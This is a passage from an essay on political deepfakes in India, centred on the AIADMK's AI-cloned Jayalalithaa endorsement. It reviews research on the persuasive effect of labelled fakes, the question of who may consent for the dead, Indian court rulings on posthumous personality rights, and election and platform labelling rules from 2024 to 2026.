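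In a 2026 article in the *International Journal of Politics, Culture and Society*, Pawelec and Łabuz reject the word "softfakes", which others use for promotional material such as testimonials by dead people. They reject it because they think such material has great potential for manipulation and deception, and because it raises concerns about human dignity. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) argues that a deepfake can be wrong even when it harms nobody.

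### What the makers told researchers

The best evidence about intentions comes from *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India. The Taiwanese interviewees were people who track or counter manipulation, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. The Indian interviews, held in the weeks just after the 2024 vote, also included creators, among them influencers, political consultants and the founders of AI firms. The researchers sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal was promotional or derogatory.

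| | Obvious use of AI | Hidden use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | "Soft fakes", such as a candidate's cloned voice singing | "Auth fakes", such as a candidate's own speech dubbed into other languages |
| Derogatory | "Deep roasts", such as opponents' faces in a comic film scene | "Deep fakes", such as a speech with a controversial statement added |

The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people, and they often made the AI obvious to avoid legal trouble or damage to their reputations. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said his team had made one image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was not real. He added that people who understood the story behind it did not care, because the message had got through anyway. His account supports the defenders' view of the creators' motives, but it also implies that disclosing the use of AI does very little to make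 a message less persuasive.

Jayalalithaa's clip fits badly into this scheme. It seems closest to the auth fake, a serious and favourable portrayal, but Daepp and colleagues define that category by the subject's authorisation, and she gave none. Her party authorised the clip, but that is not the same as her authorisation when the message is about the party's leadership. The party did not really hide its use of AI either, given the clip's thanks to technology. The promotional row also assumes that the person portrayed benefits, whereas the AIADMK portrayed Jayalalithaa to promote Palaniswami. Similarly, the TVK's video portrayed Annadurai favourably while attacking the party he founded.

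The interviews are also limited as evidence about Tamil Nadu, because the Indian fieldwork took place in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai. Creators have an obvious interest in describing their own motives favorably. Daepp and colleagues acknowledge that they spoke mainly to experts and elites, and that research on audiences is still needed.

### The 2024 result

Tamil Nadu voted on 19 April 2024. The AIADMK took 20.44% of the vote and no seats, while the DMK and its allies won all 39 with about 47%. This result doesn't show that the clip failed, because nobody knows how the party would have done without it, and a minute of audio was a tiny part of a campaign in which much else had changed.

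The largest change from 2019 was that the AIADMK and the BJP, which had fought that election together, led separate fronts in 2024. Their fronts took about 23% and 18% of the vote, and under India's first-past-the-post system this split helped the DMK's candidates win seats without a majority. In August 2023, before the clip existed, an India Today–CVoter poll also projected a sweep of 39 seats for the DMK's alliance.

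Changes in the AIADMK's vote share don't show whether Jayalalithaa's cloned voice swayed voters. The party's share rose slightly from 2019, but candidates stood on its symbol in 34 constituencies, compared with just over 20 in 2019, when its partners took the rest. A party that appears on more ballots should collect more votes across the state. In the seats it fought, its average share fell from roughly a third to under a quarter, and much of that fall presumably reflects the loss of its partners' voters.

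The results of other candidates endorsed by AI recreations of dead politicians don't show whether such messages sway voters either. Vijay Vasanth kept his seat in Kanniyakumari, while Jagan Mohan Reddy lost power in Andhra Pradesh.

Consultants disagreed before the vote about the likely effect of such messages. Devika Malik, a technology policy consultant in Delhi, told Al Jazeera that sentimental appeals from revered figures could sway voters, especially when they arrived as personal WhatsApp messages. Diggaj Mogra, director of the consultancy Jarvis, thought the novelty of AI messages would soon wear off, as it had with WhatsApp groups. New speeches by dead leaders appear to have been scarce in the 2026 campaign, which fits Mogra's prediction, though parties may have had other reasons to drop them.

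### Experiments on known fakes

No published experiment seems to have tested an endorsement by a dead politician. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people judged a fake after being warned that it was fake.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first two, Americans watched a video in which a fictional official seemed to admit taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). A control group saw a version in which background noise covered the admission. In the second experiment, the average rating was 2.14 among viewers who got no warning, 0.62 among those told beforehand that the video was fake, and −0.29 in the control group. The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the video's effect. In the first experiment, 52 of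 the warned viewers said they believed the video was fake, but 28 of them still relied on it to judge the official guilty.

The result is striking because a confession known to be fake is no evidence of guilt. If it carries over, some AIADMK members who knew the voice was a clone would still have become a little surer that Jayalalithaa favoured Palaniswami. But it may not carry over. The official was fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that participants may have treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge. Participants also knew nothing else about him, whereas Tamil voters had decades of knowledge about Jayalalithaa.

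Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found much the same in two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. An AI-generated witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run, and a deepfake warning reduced the accusation's effect without eliminating it. In the second experiment, some participants heard that the witness was a respected doctor and others that she had fraud convictions. The doctor's accusation did more damage, and the warning also reduced that damage by more. This suggests that a message in the voice of a leader the cadres revere would be persuasive, and that clear disclosure would have a real benefit. The AIADMK's thanks to "this technology" was much vaguer than the warnings in these studies.

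*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found that labels had no measurable effect on persuasion. In the experiment, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies and were told that an AI wrote it, that a human expert wrote it, or nothing about its author. Support for the policy rose by about 10 points on a 100-point scale in all three groups. But a reasoned argument about importing drugs can persuade people regardless of who wrote it, while an endorsement depends mostly on who gives it, so a label should matter more for Jayalalithaa's clip. Gallegos and colleagues also expect that labels might make more personal messages less persuasive.

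A label can also hurt the advertiser. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) reports that this happened in an online experiment at New York University with invented candidates. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* covers a study by American political consultants' own foundation, in which disclaimers made viewers more sceptical even of ads that contained no AI. Consultants have an interest in fewer disclaimers, but their result is consistent with the university experiment.

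A fake's effect on opinion may fade before polling day. Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults either a genuine political speech or a deepfake of a politician voicing extreme views. According to Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, viewers mostly disbelieved the fakes and still thought less of the politicians, but the damage had largely faded by the end of the week. The AIADMK released its clip eight weeks before Tamil Nadu voted, so the clip had less chance of influencing votes than calls in the final days would have had. The effect of a friendly message from a beloved leader may fade more slowly than that of a hostile one, but a minute of audio would have to be unusually memorable to still influence voters eight weeks later.

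Shastri guesses that AI strengthens the views people already hold and does not shift their preferences. A survey of Indonesian voters before and after their 2024 election gives this some indirect support. ISEAS (2024) reports preliminary evidence that candidates' supporters sought out material that suited them and accepted or rejected disinformation according to their loyalties. If Tamil voters behave similarly, the clip would have worked best on people who were already going to vote for the AIADMK, and its main value would have been getting them to campaign.

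The phone calls could have been used to test whether the cloned voice misled or swayed voters. A company could call a random half of a list in Jayalalithaa's voice and the other half in an ordinary one, then ask both groups how they voted and whether they thought she had really backed the candidate. IndiaSpeaks and the AIADMK do not appear to have published such a comparison.

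## Who may consent for the dead, and what Indian law says

IndiaSpeaks had permission for its calls to voters from Jayalalithaa's party, but not from her family. Whether that was enough depends on who, if anyone, can license a dead politician's voice, and the parties have been inconsistent about this. The AIADMK and the DMK have both recreated their own dead leaders with AI, yet politicians from each party objected when others recreated Annadurai and MGR.

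### Who could give permission

Jayalalithaa made her speeches as the AIADMK's leader, its cadres filled the grounds where she spoke, and voters can hold the party accountable for what it does in her name. If that gives the party control of her voice, IndiaSpeaks was right to ask the AIADMK, and the TVK should have asked the DMK about Annadurai. But a party can only give permission through whoever runs it at the time. In February 2024 that was Palaniswami, and the message asked the cadres to back him. Parties also split, so both the DMK and the AIADMK could claim to speak for Annadurai.

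Relatives have a claim to give consent that doesn't depend on party office. A fake is likely to hurt them most, and they usually decide what happens to a dead person's letters and photographs. Senthil Nayagam told Shukla that individuals soon began asking Muonium to recreate family members they were mourning, and nobody would expect a political party to approve those requests. But a politician's heir is often a politician too. Stalin, the leader whom the AI Karunanidhi praised, is Karunanidhi's son, and Rajasekhara Reddy's children were on opposite sides in 2024. Jayalalithaa had no husband or children. Her niece Deepa Jayakumar, who went to court over her image, had told a magazine that the two were estranged and that for years she was not allowed into her aunt's house.

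A family's right to block a recording is easier to defend than a right to authorise one. The relatives' feelings are a good reason to stop a recording, so IndiaSpeaks should have asked Jayalalithaa's family as well as the party. But those feelings don't show which candidate she would have supported, so the family's agreement could not have made the calls her endorsement.

Only instructions Jayalalithaa left while alive would count as her own consent, and she is not known to have left any. Politicians who are alive now could write such instructions into their wills, naming who may use their voices and for what, but it is too late for Annadurai to do so. Even a broad permission such as "use my voice for the party" would leave unclear whether the voice should be used for Palaniswami or for Panneerselvam. The safest instruction would limit the clone to words the leader had spoken or written,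 but this would make it much less useful to a campaign.

Another view is that nobody needs permission, because public figures belong to public memory. The Madras High Court took a similar position on K. Kamaraj, an earlier chief minister of Tamil Nadu, when it held that a national leader's history is not an asset that anyone can inherit. If parties or families controlled how the dead are portrayed, they could block hostile biographies and satire as well as fake endorsements. On this view, the DMK and the AIADMK have no special right to complain about the Annadurai and MGR videos. The obvious reply is that the freedom to discuss Annadurai need not include the freedom to impersonate him. Films make this distinction less clear, since an actress playing Jayalalithaa also speaks lines invented by a scriptwriter. But audiences know that convention, and films do not usually ask them to support whoever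 paid for the production.

The last possibility is that nobody may consent for the dead. Consent requires someone who can understand a proposal and refuse it, and everybody who offers to do this for a dead politician has interests of their own. Amber Sinha's objection to ascribing opinions to the dead lends some support to this view. Applied literally, however, the rule would prevent a museum from having a cloned Karunanidhi read one of his own speeches. A narrower rule against new political statements, especially endorsements, would allow that and handles both test cases better than the alternatives. Under it, the calls were wrong no matter who approved them, and the two parties would have a principled objection to other people's videos. Neither party has proposed such a rule, probably because it would have to give up its own videos too.

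### What the courts have decided

Devika Malik told Al Jazeera that India has no "enshrined rights of deceased people", although she thought consent still mattered ethically. Court rulings largely support her legal claim, and one of the most important is about Jayalalithaa.

In 2019 Jayalalithaa's niece Deepa sued to stop *Thalaivi*, A. L. Vijay's film biography of Jayalalithaa, and *Queen*, Gautham Vasudev Menon's web series about a character called Sakthi Seshadri. She relied on her own privacy and on her aunt's privacy and personality rights, which are a person's legal control over the use of their name, likeness and voice. In *O.A.No.1102 of 2019 in C.S.No.697 of 2019* (2019), a single judge of the Madras High Court refused an interim injunction and called the claims on her aunt's behalf "tenuous". The judge declined to follow a Gujarat ruling that had let a descendant of the holy man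 Jalaram Bapa sue over a film. If any descendant could do so, the judge wrote, distant relatives would "emerge from the wood work" and destroy artistic freedom. But the judge required the makers of *Thalaivi* to keep their promise to leave Deepa out, and barred *Queen* from including any character who closely resembled her.

By the time of her appeal, Deepa could show that the same court had recognised her as a legal heir in May 2020. Her lawyer also argued that Jayalalithaa had defended her privacy while alive and had won court orders to protect it. Two Madras High Court judges dismissed the appeal on 16 April 2021 in *O.S.A.No.75 of 2020* (2021). They held that privacy, reputation and personality rights end at death and that heirs cannot inherit a reputation "like a movable or immovable property", so Deepa's status as an heir made no difference. They added that the film-makers did not need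 Deepa's consent, because freedom of expression does not bind them to one version of the facts.

This ruling decided only an interim injunction, not the full suit, but its main holding is broad enough to cover a cloned voice. If Jayalalithaa's personality rights ended when she died in December 2016, Deepa had none to enforce against the AIADMK in 2024.

The court's other reasons apply less well to a voice clone. The makers of *Thalaivi* worked from a published book that Deepa had not challenged, and the film censors still had to certify the film. The AIADMK had no public record of Jayalalithaa naming Palaniswami as her heir, and no censor checks a clip before a party posts it on X. Choosing one version of the facts is also different from inventing a statement and delivering it in the subject's voice. A later court could treat cloning separately because of these differences, but a single judge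 in Chennai would first have to overcome the plain statement that personality rights end at death.

The Delhi High Court reached the same conclusion about Sushant Singh Rajput, a Bollywood actor who died in June 2020. His father sued over *Nyay: The Justice*, a film based on Rajput's life. In *Krishna Kishore Singh vs Sarla A Saraogi & Ors* (2023), Justice C. Hari Shankar refused to stop the film, which was already streaming. The judge held that Rajput's rights of privacy, publicity and personality had died with him, and that the film used information the media had already published.

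Parts of that judgment might still help someone who objected to a clone. Hari Shankar wrote that nobody may assert another person's privacy "without due authorization", and noted that the father did not claim to have any from his son. So written instructions might matter, although it is hard to see how they would revive a right that has ended.

The father also alleged passing off, the civil wrong of presenting one's own goods as somebody else's. The judge described its essence as "deception, in portraying the unreal as the real", and said the father was complaining of the opposite, a true story disguised as fiction. A cloned endorsement fits the judge's description far better than the film did. But passing off protects commercial goodwill, so a party would have to persuade a court that a founder's voice counts as such goodwill.

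Later disputes have not settled the question. The legal commentary site Mondaq reports that the Madhya Pradesh High Court upheld the release of the film *Haq* over the objections of a dead person's heirs, but it still calls whether personality rights survive death one of the most unsettled questions in Indian private law. A dispute closer to Jayalalithaa's case concerns the singer S. P. Balasubrahmanyam, who died during the Covid pandemic. Muonium had made a version of a Rajinikanth film song in his voice, and Shukla reported in May 2024 that the use of AI to imitate him was in legal dispute.

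*Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* (Waghre, 2026) mentions an AI video, posted by the Congress party in Bihar, in which Modi's late mother criticises him. The Patna High Court ordered its removal from social media in September 2025. The order was interim, and the video also attacked a living prime minister, so the case is weak authority on who controls a dead person's likeness. No Indian court appears to have decided who controls a dead person's cloned voice.

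Living people have much stronger rights than the dead. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the Bombay High Court has protected the singer Arijit Singh against AI imitations of his voice. LiveLaw's *Personality Rights* (2026) reports that the same court went further for the singer Asha Bhosle in 2025, holding that even offering a tool that turns any voice into a celebrity's without consent is a violation. Thapliyal's *Delhi High Court Decrees Amitabh Bachchan's Personality Rights Suit Against Multiple Defendants* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the court barred several defendants from unauthorised commercial use of the actor's name, image and voice. The Delhi court has lately become more cautious about such claims, according to Hindustan Times' *From Amitabh Bachchan to Janhvi Kapoor* (2026). Even so, if Jayalalithaa had been alive and had objected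 to the AIADMK's message, she would have had a serious case, provided the court treated a campaign appeal like an advertisement.

Indian criminal law protects the dead against defamation only if the statement would have harmed the person's reputation in life and whoever made it intended to hurt the feelings of the family or other near relatives. Jayalalithaa's cloned endorsement of her own party's leader would hardly meet either condition. The obscene AI images of Karunanidhi seem more likely to meet them. It is also unclear who could complain on Jayalalithaa's behalf. Menon's lawyer cited a Kerala ruling that "family" in this offence means only a husband, wife and children, and the single judge at the Madras High Court did not regard Deepa as a near relative.

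### Election and platform rules since 2024

When the AIADMK released its message, India had no rule written specifically for synthetic campaign material. The IT ministry made the first attempt the following week. In an advisory on 1 March 2024, it told platforms to get its "explicit permission" before offering unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to label synthetic media with identifiers or metadata. Waghre traces the advisory to a minister's anger at an answer from Google's Gemini about whether Modi was a fascist. As Shukla noted, an advisory has no statutory force. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that kept the labelling requirement but dropped the need for permission.

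The Election Commission of India, the constitutional body that runs elections, issued its own advisory on 6 May, 17 days after Tamil Nadu had voted. Shukla says a doctored video of the home minister, Amit Shah, prompted it, and Waghre says it followed a Delhi High Court petition on deepfakes, which could both be true. The Commission told parties to remove deepfakes within three hours of receiving notice, but did not say what counted as notice. It also told them not to spread misleading material or posts "that impersonate another person", including synthetic ones, according to the Delhi Chief Electoral Officer's slides, *Social Media fake news and hate speech* (2024).

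On 16 January 2025 the Commission asked parties to label synthetic campaign material, and on 24 October it set out how. The Morung Express' *ECI asks Bihar parties to disclose if campaign content is AI-generated* quotes the main terms. The label must read "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced", "Synthetic Content" or something similar, and cover at least a tenth of the visible area, or the first tenth of an audio clip. The metadata or caption must name the entity responsible for generating the material. Parties must also keep internal records of everything they make with AI. Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025) reports that the advisory applies at all general elections and by-elections until further orders.

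The IT ministry then gave platforms binding duties by amending the IT Rules, which govern online intermediaries. It notified the amendment on 10 February 2026, and the amendment took effect on 20 February, according to Bar and Bench (2026). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Corrigenda* (2026), issued on 26 February, corrected the amendment's references to the criminal codes. The amendment covers artificially made audio or video that "appears to be real, authentic, or true" and portrays a person or event in a way people are likely to mistake for real. The law firm Freshfields, which quotes the definition, says it includes voice cloning but not AI-written text.

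For synthetic material that is otherwise lawful, platforms must clearly label visual content, put a spoken disclosure before audio, and embed permanent metadata where technically feasible, according to SCC Online (2026). They must also stop users from removing the label or the metadata. Platforms now have three hours to comply with a government or court order, down from 36, according to LexisNexis (2026).

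### The 2024 message under the current rules

Suppose the AIADMK posted the same minute of audio on X today to open an election campaign.

| Rule | What it would require |
|---|---|
| IT ministry advisory, March 2024 | A label or metadata from the platform, without statutory force |
| Election Commission, May 2024 | No misleading or impersonating material; removal within three hours of notice |
| Election Commission, January and October 2025 | An AI label over the first six seconds or so, the maker's name in the caption or metadata, and an internal record |
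| IT Rules, as amended in 2026 | A spoken disclosure before the audio and permanent metadata, both the platform's duty; removal within three hours of a government or court order |
| Personality rights, as the Madras High Court reads them | No consent from Deepa or any other heir |

Under the October 2025 labelling requirement, the voice's thanks to "this technology" would no longer be enough, because it comes after the greeting and does not mention AI. The party would also have to disclose who made the clone, which is still not on record for the 2024 message. The requirement would apply to phone calls too, since it covers any synthetic audio used for campaigning. A removal rule is of little use for calls, because the voter has already heard the message by the time anyone complains.

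Deccan Herald reports that the October advisory bars unlawful content that "misrepresents the identity, appearance, or voice of any person" if that person has not consented and voters are reasonably likely to be deceived. Under that wording, a lack of consent matters only if the content is also unlawful and likely to deceive. Waghre summarises the clause more broadly, as a ban on content that is unlawful or that uses somebody's voice without consent. Under that reading, the message might be banned altogether, because Jayalalithaa cannot consent and the advisory names nobody who can consent for her. The quoted wording is the better guide, but it leaves open whether "any person" includes the dead.

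The impersonation rule of May 2024 is another risk for the party, since the script begins by announcing that Jayalalithaa is speaking. The party would answer that a clearly labelled clip deceives nobody, which is fair as far as the speaker's identity is concerned. But none of the rules directly addresses a listener who knows the voice is synthetic and still concludes that Jayalalithaa favoured Palaniswami.

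The AIADMK could probably still release the message, including its attacks and endorsement, if it labelled the clip properly and named the maker. It would not need the family's permission. The TVK could do the same with Annadurai, and the DMK would have no clear right to stop it. The Commission might have less power over a clip released before it calls an election. The original came out three weeks before the Commission called the election.

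Enforcement has been weak. On the eve of voting in Maharashtra in November 2024, the BJP's official account posted what it called leaked recordings that implicated a rival politician in a scam. Fact-checkers' analyses indicated that at least three were AI-generated. Waghre found no public evidence that the Commission had acted, and the posts were still up in January 2026.
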